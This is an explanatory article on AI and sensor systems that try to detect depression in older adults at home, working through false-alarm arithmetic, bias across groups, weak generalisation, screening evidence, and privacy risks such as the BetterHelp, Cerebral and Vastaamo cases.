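Take 1,000 older adults, 100 of them depressed, and a system whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. It flags 80 of the 100 depressed people and misses the other 20. It also flags 180 of the 900 people who aren't depressed. That makes 260 alerts, of which 80 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 31%. The general formula is:

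positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of the group who are depressed. It changes the result a great deal even when the software stays the same:

| Depressed people per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of flagged people who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 188 | 12 | 20% |
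| 100 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 250 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 57% |
| 420 | 336 | 116 | 84 | 74% |

The first row matches WHO's estimate for people of Ada's age. The third matches the University of York's *CASCADE* (2025), a study of older patients in northern England in which about a quarter had depression. That share is higher than WHO's, probably because the study counts milder symptoms. The last row matches Depresjon, a public collection of wrist-sensor recordings in which 23 of the 55 participants had depression. A developer who tested on a group like that could accurately report that three in four flags were correct, while a care company using the same software in ordinary flats could find that only one in five were.

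The South Korean companion-robot study is a real example: only 9 of the 37 people its model flagged (24%) were depressed.

### The figures for wearables

Better software would help, and wearables have some of the best published accuracy figures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier studies in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* and estimated a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%. They calculated that in a group where 20% of people are depressed, 76% of those flagged would be depressed. If 100 people in 1,000 were depressed, there would be 89 true alarms and 63 false ones, so 59% of those flagged would be depressed.

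Those figures probably overstate how well the technology works. Eleven of the 16 studies used Depresjon, so the meta-analysis repeatedly counts many of the same 55 people, whose average age was 40. Each team also tested its model on data from the same source as its training data (internal validation). Liu and colleagues judged that only 6 of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias in how they evaluated their models.

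Two of the Depresjon studies show how much accuracy depends on the analysis. Jakobsen's team classified each of the 55 people once, and its neural network reached a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 78%. Rodríguez-Ruiz's team used 3,574 samples from the same people and reached 99% on both. Using only night-time recordings may have helped, but taking many samples from each person also allows the leakage that inflated accuracy in the wristband study of mood.

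The meta-analysis also covers two studies that tried to detect when someone was having a depressive episode, which is closer to what a monitor in Ada's flat would do. Sensitivity was 86%, but specificity was only 65%. At that specificity, the software would flag 315 of the 900 people without depression.

### Testing every week

A questionnaire at the doctor's gives one result, but a home monitor can give a new one every week. Suppose the monitor's specificity is 95%, much better than in the first example. Someone who isn't depressed then has a 95% chance of getting through any one week without a false alarm. If errors are independent from week to week, the chance of getting through all 52 weeks without one is 0.95⁵², or about 7%. About 93% of people without depression would therefore get at least one false alarm in a year.

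Real errors aren't independent. If Ada's bad hip triggers an alert this week, it will probably trigger another next week. Successive results may also share data, since a weekly score based on the past fortnight reuses half the data from the previous score. If errors repeated perfectly, instead of being independent like rolls of the die, the software would flag the same 45 of the 900 people every week, and only 5% would ever get a false alarm.

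The share of people who would get at least one false alarm in a year lies somewhere between 5% and 93%. In a hypothetical case, 90 of the 900 people have something lasting that looks like depression, such as arthritis or a partner who needs help at night. The software wrongly flags each of them in 41% of weeks and each of the other 810 in 1% of weeks. That still averages 45 false alarms a week, so the specificity remains 95%. But about 47% of the 900 would get at least one false alarm in a year, and the 90 would receive more than four-fifths of all the false alarms.

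Fewer people get a false alarm this way, but those who do may find it harder to disprove. Twenty alerts in a year look like strong evidence of depression, even if the same hip caused all 20. Waiting for two alerts in a row doesn't solve the problem. That rule would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% if errors were independent, but here each of the 90 would still have about a 17% chance of a false alarm in any given pair of weeks.

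Missed cases persist for the same reason. If a system with 80% sensitivity made independent errors each week, it would miss a depressed person four weeks in a row only about once in 600 times. But if Ada's depression doesn't change how she moves around the flat, the motion sensors will miss it every week.

### Accuracy on new people

The calculations above hold only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the software is used on a new group, and often they don't. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* describes a method that predicted depression accurately from students' movements but did only slightly better than chance in a varied sample from across the United States.

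*Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for 650 Americans whose phones recorded location and screen use for 16 weeks. The best model had an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. A lack of depressed participants can't explain this, because 46% of the questionnaire results were in the depressed range.

Adler and colleagues found that the link between a behaviour and depression could reverse from one group to another. Using the phone more in the morning was associated with a lower risk of depression among people aged 18 to 25, but a higher risk among those aged 65 to 74. A regular daily pattern of movement was associated with lower risk among people with jobs and higher risk among people on disability. The researchers suggest that some people on low incomes were travelling to deal with bureaucracy, or to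 jobs that exposed them to Covid during the study, which used data from 2019 to 2021. A model that treats movement as a sign of lower risk will misjudge these people.

Adler and colleagues propose building separate models for different groups as a remedy, but the GPS researchers had already tried this, and it did not substantially improve their predictions. Another remedy is to train a model on each person's own history, which raised the AUC in Adler's study to 0.68. But the team got an AUC above 0.80 by assuming that everyone's first questionnaire score would never change. A developer who sells a personalised monitor should have to show that it predicts better than this simple assumption.

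Only 25 of the 650 participants were 65 or over, and three of those were 75 or over, so the study shows very little about how such a model would work for someone Ada's age.

Video models have trouble with new settings too. *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 148 mothers discussing a family problem with their child and of 50 patients in clinical interviews. Models that combined facial expression with head movement reached about 62% or 63% accuracy on new people in the same setting, where guessing would give 50%. When they were trained in one setting and tested in the other, accuracy fell to about 50%. The best result across settings was 54%, using facial expression alone.

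The two sets of recordings also differed in how the researchers defined depression and where they put the camera, so the change of setting may not explain the whole drop. But an operator who uses such a model on Ben's vlog changes all three.

### Who gets the errors?

The errors vary by employment and age. Adler and colleagues compared the risk scores of healthy people in one group with those of depressed people in the others. Healthy unemployed people scored higher than depressed people from other employment groups 62% of the time, and healthy people aged 65 to 74 scored higher than depressed people of other ages 54% of the time. Depressed employees, by contrast, tended to score too low, scoring higher than healthy people from other employment groups only 43% of the time.

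The model also tended to score young people and men too low. If Ada and Ben both carried phones running it, the more likely mistakes would be a false alarm about Ada and a missed case for Ben. Among Black participants, it identified depression no better than chance. The differences in average score between groups were small after the team adjusted for other characteristics, but the model separated depressed from healthy people so weakly that small differences could easily change who ranked higher.

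Bias between men and women can also change direction. The first model trained on D-Vlog's student-labelled videos did worse on women, even though twice as many of the videos feature women as men. In *Use your words*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Meyberg (2024) rebuilt that model and again found that it did better on men, though by a smaller margin. With the 827 videos whose transcripts were still available, the gap shrank and sometimes reversed. In the versions that combined sound and video, women whom the students had labelled as not depressed were more likely than men with the same label to be wrongly flagged as depressed.

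Adding transcripts made the models more accurate. But when Meyberg removed explicit mentions of depression, the gap between men and women generally widened in women's favour, which suggests that the models had relied on those words more for men. Meyberg tried several standard corrections, including giving under-represented groups more weight in training, but none reduced the bias consistently.

The test set included only 57 men, so a few videos could create or remove a gap between men and women. Bilalpur and colleagues had the same problem when comparing racial groups. Their facial-expression model was the fairest of four in clinical interviews and the least fair with the mothers, but only seven of the 50 patients weren't White. An operator who checks for bias only once, on a small test set, could find none by chance even if the system is biased.

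In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley (2020) used a popular set of research interviews to show that unbalanced data can make a model look better than it is. The cause of differences between groups is also often unclear. In *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024) compared American and Chinese data and couldn't tell whether the differences came from how people show depression or from how researchers had collected the recordings. Large language models need the same checks, and *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) compares their bias with that of older neural networks.

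### What a false alarm does

The best evidence on what happens after a positive result comes from questionnaire screening. A review for NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, cites a study that screened more than 60,000 people. About 7% had raised depressive symptoms or suicidal thoughts, and within eight weeks 70% of those had received an antidepressant, a referral or follow-up care. Many of them may have needed it, but the review warns that screening may lead to people being labelled and treated without benefit.

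Doctors can't always correct the system's mistakes. According to *The Dangerous Liaison Between Depression and Cardiovascular Disease*, the two conditions share symptoms, so a doctor may mistake a heart patient's passing reaction to a frightening diagnosis for major depression, or attribute real depression to heart disease. The first mistake seems more likely if a monitor has already flagged the patient for depression.

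Other harms are plausible even if everyone acts in good faith, but there is little direct evidence of them from passive monitoring. After a false alarm, Ada might get an unrequested call from a nurse and feel ashamed when she learns what it is about. She might stop trusting her son, or change her bedtime to avoid setting off more alerts. If she later has a fall, her family could cite a year of depression alerts as one reason she shouldn't live at home.

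False alarms can also make people ignore the true ones. If Ada's son rings after each of the first six alerts and she is fine every time, he may not ring after the seventh.

A helpline number he doesn't need only irritates Ben for a moment, but a needless visit from the police could frighten him, and he might stop posting.

### What a missed case does

Missing a case of depression doesn't always lead to a worse outcome. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)*, an English study, cites WHO research in 15 cities worldwide. Patients with unrecognised depression had milder symptoms at the start than patients whose doctors had recognised it, and did no worse afterwards. But later studies suggest that a significant minority of people who could benefit from treatment still go undetected.

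But those patients had not received a reassuring score. The danger is that people will do less because they have a monitor. In the example with 100 depressed people in 1,000, the system leaves 740 people unflagged, and 720 of them (97%) aren't depressed, but 90% of the whole group weren't depressed to begin with. If Ada's son used to visit every Sunday and now checks the app instead, he gains a little certainty and loses a fairly good way of noticing that his mother is low.

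A care agency could make the same trade on a larger scale by sending fewer carers to clients with good scores. This harm is expected but not documented, though it would be easy to measure. Any trial of a home monitor should count visits and phone calls before and after installation.

### Does screening for depression help?

Official bodies disagree about whether screening for depression improves people's health. Their advice is about questionnaires, which have far more evidence behind them than passive monitoring.

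In the United States, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends screening all adults for depression, including those aged 65 or over, in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023). The panel's grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover without charging the patient. *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* reports that the panel has moderate certainty that screening brings a moderate net benefit, though how often to screen is still unclear. In November 2026 the panel, with eight new members, met to take up recommendations for the first time since March 2025. The agenda items described in AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) include depression around pregnancy but not the general adult recommendation.

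Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the evidence review behind the American position linked screening programmes to less depression after six to 12 months, with an odds ratio of 0.60. If 50 in 100 unscreened people were depressed at that point, that ratio would mean about 37 or 38 in 100 screened people were.

By contrast, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) recommends against screening all adults with a questionnaire and a cutoff score, because the evidence suggests little or no effect on health. It calls this a strong recommendation but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. The advice doesn't cover people with a history of depression or those whose doctor already suspects it.

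Britain doesn't recommend screening either. The reasons given in *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026), from the UK National Screening Committee, include the large number of people the test would wrongly identify and doubts about whether treating milder depression prevents worse depression later. A new search found only three studies on whether screening reduces illness or death. In the one study of the general population, people who were screened were slightly less likely to enter a psychiatric hospital, but there was no reduction in suicide. The other two found little or no difference in quality of life. The search didn't find enough new evidence to justify a fuller review, and a public consultation on that finding closed in August 2026.

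The disagreement may be partly about what comes with the screening. Baird, Byrne and colleagues (2024) write in *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* that there is limited evidence that screening improves outcomes when screened and unscreened patients have access to the same treatment. If a programme adds both a questionnaire and a nurse, any benefit may come from the nurse rather than the questionnaire.

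### When the alert goes to a doctor

CASCADE is the closest test of what a home monitor would do if it worked, because it sent alerts about older people to their doctors. The researchers contacted 15,849 patients, and 1,020 who weren't already known to have depression took part. The 157 who scored at least 5 on the 15-item GDS and their doctors were sent letters. Because the score determined who got an alert, there was no random comparison group. The researchers instead looked for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff, reasoning that people just above and just below it should be much alike apart from the alert.

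Depression scores fell only very slightly in the six months after the alerts, too little for the University of York team to call the screening helpful. Zhao, Torgerson and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of depression case finding* that alerting people cost £37 more per person and left them worse off by the equivalent of about two days of full health. The cost estimate is shaky because only 36 of the 157 people alerted supplied complete data, and the alerts looked like good value when the team compared only people with scores close to the cutoff.

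The study by Baird and colleagues is more encouraging. In a trial on preventing falls, researchers wrote to the doctors of the 52 participants who scored 10 or more on the same scale. Six months later, these participants scored about one point lower than expected, but the effect was statistically significant only in the simplest analyses. More flexible analyses estimated a smaller drop or even an increase, and none could rule out no effect. Of the 52, 31 had dropped below 10, though 30 of those 31 still had mild depression.

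So alerting the doctor by letter might help people with severe symptoms a little. These alerts came from a questionnaire patients filled in themselves. Alerts from a less accurate source seem unlikely to do better.

### "It's only a conversation starter"

Developers can reply that nobody will treat Ada based on a motion sensor, that the flag only prompts someone to ask how she is, and that a needless chat does her no harm. This is fair, and the CASCADE interviews give it some support. Participants thought the study might help people talk to their doctor about feeling depressed, and patients wanted the questionnaires to continue.

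Some patients did not get the support they wanted from their doctor. The doctors and nurses doubted they would have the time or money to keep the scheme going. They also worried that very depressed people might not fill in the form.

Suppose the conversation is the PHQ-9, which has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%. Of the 260 people flagged in the first example, 68 depressed people and 27 others would score above the cutoff. The share who are depressed would rise from 31% of those flagged to 72% of those above the cutoff. In practice it would probably rise less, because a bad hip also adds points for poor sleep and tiredness.

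But the two steps together find only 68 of the 100 depressed people, whereas giving the questionnaire to all 1,000 would find 85. Avoiding 740 questionnaires means missing 17 more people who needed help, which isn't worth it if people would happily answer nine questions. Monitoring makes more sense for people who wouldn't answer them, but then the second step can't be a questionnaire either, and somebody has to go and see them.

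The 260 conversations would take staff 130 hours if each lasted half an hour. At that length, the weekly system with 95% specificity would require more than 22 hours of calls a week for every 1,000 people monitored, just to follow up on false alarms. That is over half of a full-time job.

People who do turn out to be depressed need much more than a call. *How should we implement collaborative care for older people with depression* describes a British trial in which a case manager assessed each patient at home, followed up in person or by phone, and encouraged patients to take any antidepressants their doctor had prescribed. Even this low-intensity programme took an average of six sessions over seven or eight weeks, which would mean 480 sessions for the 80 people correctly flagged in the first example.

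The American College of Preventive Medicine (2026) wants every primary care practice to screen for depression and to have systems for accurate diagnosis, referral and treatment. A company that sells a monitor to Ada's son has no such system unless it pays for one or has an agreement with her doctor. Without either, the alert goes to her son's phone, and he has to work out for himself whether she is depressed or just had a bad week with her hip.

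## Who else could use the data or the result?

Once an alert about Ada reaches her son's phone, he can show it to her doctor, his sister or the manager of a care home. The company that sent the alert keeps a copy, along with the sensor log behind it. Other people and organisations could also use the alert or the log, although the law limits some of these uses.

| Who | What they could gain | How it could reach them | What the concern rests on |
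|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Early warning, or ammunition in an argument about moving | An app that sends alerts | Ordinary use of these products |
| Care providers | A way to decide whom to visit first | A dashboard or patient record | Criminal charges over alleged snooping in hospital records |
| Landlords | A hint that a tenant may soon need more support | Sensors fitted throughout a retirement block | Incentives, not a particular case |
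| Insurers | A reason to charge more or refuse cover | Application forms, or discounts for sharing data | Incentives, not a particular case |
| Employers | A guess about who will need sick leave | Work devices, networks and staff files | A fine for keeping diagnoses in staff files |
| Advertisers | Likely buyers of therapy or medication | Tracking tools in a website or app | US action against therapy companies |
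| Police | Someone to check on, or evidence | A platform's referral, or a legal demand | Meta's referrals to emergency services |
| Courts | Evidence about someone's state of mind | A legal demand, or one side in a dispute | Fears among patients and nurses |

### Relatives and care providers

The purpose of monitoring is often to alert someone else. In *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 林 and 乐 (2026) describe an older woman in Wuxi whose home had a radar monitor. At 1.10 am on 16 February 2026, the monitor sent an alert that she had left her bed. The company's staff rang her three times, got no answer and called her family at 1.15. Relatives found that she had slipped in the living room, and the staff called an ambulance at 1.29.

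Relatives can learn far more than that from other devices. Rowlands (2026), in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, summarises an article by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with a device called Sensi. It records coughs, toilet flushes and snippets of private conversation. Blum asks for his father's consent, but a friend who drops in for coffee may not know that the son can hear about the visit.

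Care providers need access to records to do their jobs, which makes misuse hard to prove. In Finland, prosecutors charged 52 people over alleged snooping in an injured doctor's records in 2023. Nearly all of them deny the charges, according to Pohjola's *Urkittiinko OYSissa vammautuneen lääkärin tietoja uteliaisuudesta vai osana normaalia työskentelyä?* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether the staff looked out of curiosity or as part of their normal work.

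Even proper access can cause trouble if the record contains a guess. Noimann-Zander (2026), in *When healthcare AI infers distress, providers need rules*, warns that an inferred label can influence a patient's referrals and treatment, and how later clinicians see them. Noimann-Zander, who founded a technology company, proposes storing the observation, the software's output and the clinician's judgement separately. Ada's record might then read "up four times a night", "software: probable depression" and "doctor: painful hip". If it held only the software's entry, the next doctor could take it for a diagnosis.

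### Employers, insurers and landlords

Employers can hold this kind of information even without a depression monitor. The Finnish data protection authority fined the ferry company Viking Line €230,000 after a former employee complained, according to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine in the amount of 230 000 euros*. The employee said the company had kept their health data in its staff system for 20 years and that some of the diagnoses were wrong. An inference that Ben is depressed could stay on file for just as long, and if it were wrong, he would be less likely to notice because no doctor would have told him about it.

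A score can be nearly useless to Ada's doctor and still make money for an insurer. In the earlier example of 1,000 older adults, only 31% of the people the system flagged were depressed, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. An insurer that charged the flagged group more would be pricing the group's risk roughly correctly while overcharging most of its members. An advertiser selling antidepressants could also profit from the list.

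A landlord, such as the manager of a retirement block, might use the score to arrange more support for Ada, or to argue that she can no longer live there independently. The second use is worse if the manager also runs the sensors, because Ada would have to challenge evidence that the manager controls.

### Police and courts

Meta's referrals to the emergency services show that a platform's estimate of suicide risk can already bring police to someone's door. Depression scores could also become evidence. If Ada changed her will in March, a disappointed relative might ask a court for her scores from that month to suggest that she wasn't herself. *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (Gooding, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian workshop on monitoring in psychiatric wards, where participants asked whether courts could subpoena such data in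 the future, though they had not seen a case.

Court proceedings can expose other people too. Kemppainen (2026), in *Tietosuojaoikeudenkäynnissä paljastui sivullisen potilaan tietoja, Pohde aloitti selvityksen vasta nyt*, reports that a Finnish court hearing a data protection case publicly discussed an exhibit containing the health information of an uninvolved patient. Ada's sensor log would also record her husband's activity at night and her sister's Thursday visits.

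### Therapy companies and advertisers

Some of the best-documented disclosures of mental-health data were to advertisers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has taken action against two online therapy companies, BetterHelp and Cerebral, over such disclosures. In both cases, customers had supplied the information themselves to get treatment, so neither involved passive monitoring.

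BetterHelp asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts, and promised to keep their health data private except for limited purposes such as counselling. The FTC alleged that it then gave Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information. BetterHelp also had Facebook find people similar to certain customers who had been in therapy before and show them its adverts. This brought in tens of thousands of paying users. Someone like Ben could therefore have seen an advert for therapy because he resembled BetterHelp's customers, without visiting its site.

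According to the complaint, BetterHelp put no limits on what the recipients did with the data, so Facebook could use it for its own research. The FTC's order, finalised in 2023, required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, stop sharing health data for advertising, and tell the recipients to delete what they had received.

In 2024 the FTC alleged that Cerebral had passed on sensitive information about nearly 3.2 million people, including names, prescription histories and insurance details, to firms such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. It did this through tracking tools, which companies add to websites and apps to analyse visitors and target adverts. Cerebral also posted promotional cards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, in wording that appeared to reveal their diagnoses. For several months it failed to block former employees from patients' records.

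Cerebral admitted in its *Notice to Consumers* that it shared users' information without their permission. The settlement bans the company from using health information for most advertising. Cerebral also had to pay more than $7 million, but nearly $5.1 million of that was for refunds over its cancellation practices. The civil penalty was $10 million, but Cerebral had to pay only $2 million because it couldn't afford the rest. Even if the whole $2 million were for the privacy violations, it would come to about 63 cents for each person affected.

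In a newer case that is still in dispute, the FTC sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers in July 2026, alleging that it shared customers' health data with Meta and Snap (CBS News, *FTC sues Hims & Hers, alleging it shared people's health data*). The company called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). Five states joined the suit in November (FTC, 2026).

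A company selling depression monitors to families would probably have a website, an app and a marketing budget too. Suppose Ada's son opens a page called "Mum's mood this week" and the page contains a tracking tool. The tool could reveal the result to an advertising firm even if nobody at the monitoring company had decided to share it. BetterHelp's customers knew they had answered questions about depression, but Ada might not know that her score existed, and so would have no reason to ask who had received it.

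### The Vastaamo breach

Hackers can also steal data from the companies that hold it. *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* (Hård af Segerstad, 2026) reports that Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, left its patient database exposed to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019. A hacker took the records of about 33,000 patients in 2018. In 2020 he tried to extort money from the company, then from the patients. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that more than 24,000 people received demands. When many refused to pay, their therapy notes appeared online.

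The Finnish regulator concluded that the psychotherapy centre Vastaamo must have known by March 2019 that patient data had disappeared, about 18 months before it reported an attack. The regulator fined the company €608,000 for poor security and for failing to report the breach, according to the EDPB's *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022). By then Vastaamo was bankrupt, and the fine was to be paid only after all other claims, including any compensation for patients.

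The courts took years to deal with the people involved. In December 2025 an appeal court acquitted Vastaamo's former chief executive, finding no sufficiently clear breach of a mandatory security requirement. The hacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who denies the attack, lost his last chance to appeal in July 2026, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). His sentence of nearly seven years stood, but he was free at the time and police issued a wanted notice.

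Vastaamo was also a therapy service, and its notes were far more revealing than a record of which room Ada is in. But a thief who stole her sensor log would learn when she sleeps and when the flat is empty, which Vastaamo's notes generally wouldn't show. An extortionist could use even a wrong depression score, since Ben might pay to keep a false label from his employer. Companies may also have less reason to warn people after a breach. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the FTC has rescinded a policy requiring health apps and smart devices to do so.

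### How a safety check becomes a mood check

Safety monitors and depression monitors can use the same data. In Hefei, door sensors raise an alert after 24 hours without activity. In the city's Luyang District, the alerts can involve relatives, community workers and local officials. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports about a dozen alerts a day from more than 600 homes, including those from smoke detectors. That is around seven per home per year, which seems manageable.

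To raise such an alert, the system needs only the time the door last moved. If the operator kept a record of every opening for six months, it could also count how often each resident went out, and Thielke and colleagues found that people spent less time away from home in weeks of low mood. The district could add this count by installing new software and using the existing sensors.

A community centre in another part of Hefei assesses mood openly. Its robot uses cameras to analyse facial expressions, eye features and small body movements, combines them with physiological signals and produces a report on the person's mental state. The article gives no accuracy figures and doesn't say who receives the report. A visitor who chooses to use the robot and takes the report home has had a health check, perhaps a poor one, but sending the report to a community official would make it an assessment for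 somebody else.

Guangzhou's scheme uses water and electricity data, so it doesn't need a device in the living room. The city's civil affairs bureau works with the utility companies to model each participating household's normal use, then looks for long gaps or sudden surges. In one case, the scheme detected two hours of continuous water use at the home of a 76-year-old who lived alone. Staff rang and learned that the resident was staying with relatives. The family went to the flat and found a dripping tap.

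That alert was useful, but not for the scheme's intended purpose. The bureau told 林 and 乐 that family visits, holidays and short hospital stays can cause false alarms, which take up community workers' time. Participation is voluntary, and some older people have raised concerns about the data. The bureau sends the result of every check back to the utilities to improve their models. If those results include the reason for an alarm, the water company could learn that a customer has been in hospital.

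Neither report describes the door sensors or the utility meters as estimating mood. However, a care home in Shanghai already has a companion robot that talks to residents and collects information about their daily lives, which the home uses both to monitor their safety and to prevent emotional problems. This kind of expansion can happen without bad intentions. A hospital manager in the Australian workshop said of health organisations that "these things just happen without people thinking about it properly".

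### How people react to being watched

Gooding and colleagues held their workshop online in December 2021 with 16 people, including three who had used mental-health services and seven nurses. The participants discussed bedroom sensors, including video cameras, whose software tracks patients' pulse, breathing and movement. Australian psychiatric wards weren't using these systems, so the participants were predicting how people would react. The three service users were also experienced advocates and may have been more critical than most patients.

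One of them said she would try to smash the device, and that the more distressed she was, the less safe it would make her feel. She also expected monitoring in the bedroom would only move self-harm to the bathroom. Others thought patients might avoid services that used it. A nurse worried that staff would become complacent, and one of the two technology vendors agreed that they could develop a false sense of security.

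Evidence also comes from hospitals that use such systems. In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) confirm that patients in their study of Oxevision at a high-secure hospital described paranoia and anxiety. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* also mentions patients who felt that such monitoring was making them more unwell.

The usual alternative to a sensor is a nurse coming in with a torch during the night. Nurses in the workshop disliked these checks, and one called them "terrible". Some patients might prefer a sensor that let them sleep. In *Balancing security and therapy* (Ghanbari Jolfaei, Nasr Esfahani and colleagues, 2026), psychiatric inpatients were moderately accepting of CCTV, mainly because it made them feel safer. In *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, 22 of 52 surveyed patients and relatives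 thought video monitoring protected safety "very well", while only three voiced concerns.

The research on benefits is weaker than it looks. Gooding and colleagues cite a review that found nine British studies of these ward systems. Eight reported conflicts of interest, and the reviewers rated those eight low quality. A journal later retracted a study that had reported less self-harm. It did so over an undeclared conflict of interest, not an error found in the data.

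Ada may not react like a patient on a locked ward, because she can leave her flat, her motion detectors take no pictures, and most of the Philadelphia volunteers hardly noticed their sensors after a while. But a depression monitor, unlike a fall alarm, can record an improvement when she has only changed her habits. If Ada learns that getting up at three brings a worried call from her son, she may lie awake in bed instead. The software will record a better night's sleep and her score will improve, although she feels just as bad.

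She might also stop telling him things, assuming he already knows. One of the Australian service users said that no electronic monitor "will tell you that my hope was just crushed", and that staff could find this out only by talking and listening.

### Care or surveillance?

The Wuxi radar monitored a woman in her bed at one in the morning, which was both surveillance and good care. To tell the two apart, it is more useful to ask what the person being monitored can do about it than whether the installer has good intentions, since nearly everyone who installs a monitor has them.

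Ada should be able to tell when the monitoring is on. A patient who is awake during a night check on a ward can see the nurse at the door, but a sensor doesn't show when it is monitoring. Gooding and colleagues suggest notifying patients when monitoring is active, limiting it to certain hours and giving them a screen that shows their data. Guangzhou's bureau, however, sees it as an advantage that residents don't notice the monitoring. Unnoticed monitoring is probably less annoying, but it also makes it easier for residents to forget that they can leave the scheme.

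Refusing monitoring only works if staff then switch the system off, and one service user in the workshop doubted that they would. A vendor asked why sensors should need consent when night checks don't, and a nurse replied that a glance through the door doesn't automatically record anyone's physiological data. The nurse has the better argument, because someone can ask a patient before starting a permanent record, even though she can't meaningfully refuse a glance.

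Control over the result may matter most in a family. Suppose Ada's system sends every depression alert to her first and lets her decide whether to forward it. The same sensors and software could instead send the alert to her son, and she would learn of it when he rang. Sending it to him first treats her as the subject of the information rather than the person who needs it.

The system may fail the people it is supposed to help, because a depressed person may not forward anything. Ada could name someone in advance to receive the alert if she hasn't responded within, say, three days. That person could be her son, or her sister, who already visits every Thursday.

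## How little data would be enough?

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose requires. The case for it is that a company can't lose Ada's sensor log, sell it or hand it to a court if it never held the log. The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. As a practical test, an operator can ask which data it could remove without losing the benefit.

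The door alert in Hefei passes this test easily because it needs to store only a single timestamp. Depression software is harder to test because its purpose is to predict as well as possible, and almost any signal might improve a prediction.

In *The SERENADE project*, Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues (2025) are looking for signs of cognitive decline in people who live alone in Milan. They use sensors on the fridge, the food cupboards, the medicine cupboard and the front door. Other sensors detect shower humidity, the power a microwave draws and toothbrush use. Each has a sensible clinical reason, since people in decline may cook less, miss pills or neglect their teeth. But the same reasoning would justify a sensor on the letterbox, so a clinical reason alone does not limit how much data is collected.

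In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) gave operators a way to calculate how little data they need. The operator decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, then removes as much data as it can within that limit. With a bank's telemarketing records, the researchers could keep 18.75% of the data and lose 2% of accuracy, or keep 6.25% and lose 5%.

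When the researchers repeated one such reduction five times, the remaining datasets overlapped by about a quarter at most. Many different selections were therefore good enough, so an operator could justify almost any item as part of one of them. The researchers also started with all the data, and by that point most of Ada's privacy would be gone.

The answer also depends on how the operator measures the benefit. Labelling every result "not depressed", without any sensors, would have been slightly more accurate than the Australian smart-home researchers' system. The sensors and background details were useful when judged by AUC, but neither measure shows whether anyone got help. An operator should have to name a benefit to the resident before installing anything, start with the fewest sensors that might provide it, and add another only if it improves results in homes whose data wasn't used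 to develop the software.

### Is a home without cameras private?

Researchers often treat the absence of a camera as proof of privacy. *MARAuder's Map* (2025) describes ambient sensors that monitor cooking, medication and personal hygiene "without compromising user comfort and privacy". *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) also calls such sensors privacy-preserving and cites work that used meal times and night-time bathroom visits to predict declining health.

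These sensors don't record faces, which gives some protection if a stranger gets hold of the data. But the company that installed Ada's sensors knows her address, so it can tell whose bathroom it is monitoring without seeing her face.

The table compares what different sensors could reveal if someone put them in the relevant room. The entries on sexual activity are inferences from what each sensor measures, not findings from a study.

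| Sensor | What it records | Visitors | Sexual activity | Toilet use | Absence from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detector | Movement in a room | Often, from unusual activity | A hint at most | Yes | Probably, after a long gap |
| Door contact | Opening and closing | Often, from the front door | No | Only if fitted to the bathroom door | Usually |
| Radar | Movement, breathing and heartbeat | Yes, within range | Plausibly | Yes | Yes, if it covers enough of the home |
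| Wi-Fi sensing | Changes in a radio signal | Yes, by counting people | Plausibly | Perhaps, from location | Yes |
| Microphone | Sound, including speech | Yes, often by name | Yes | Yes, from the flush | Probably, from silence |
| Camera | Images | Yes, with faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |

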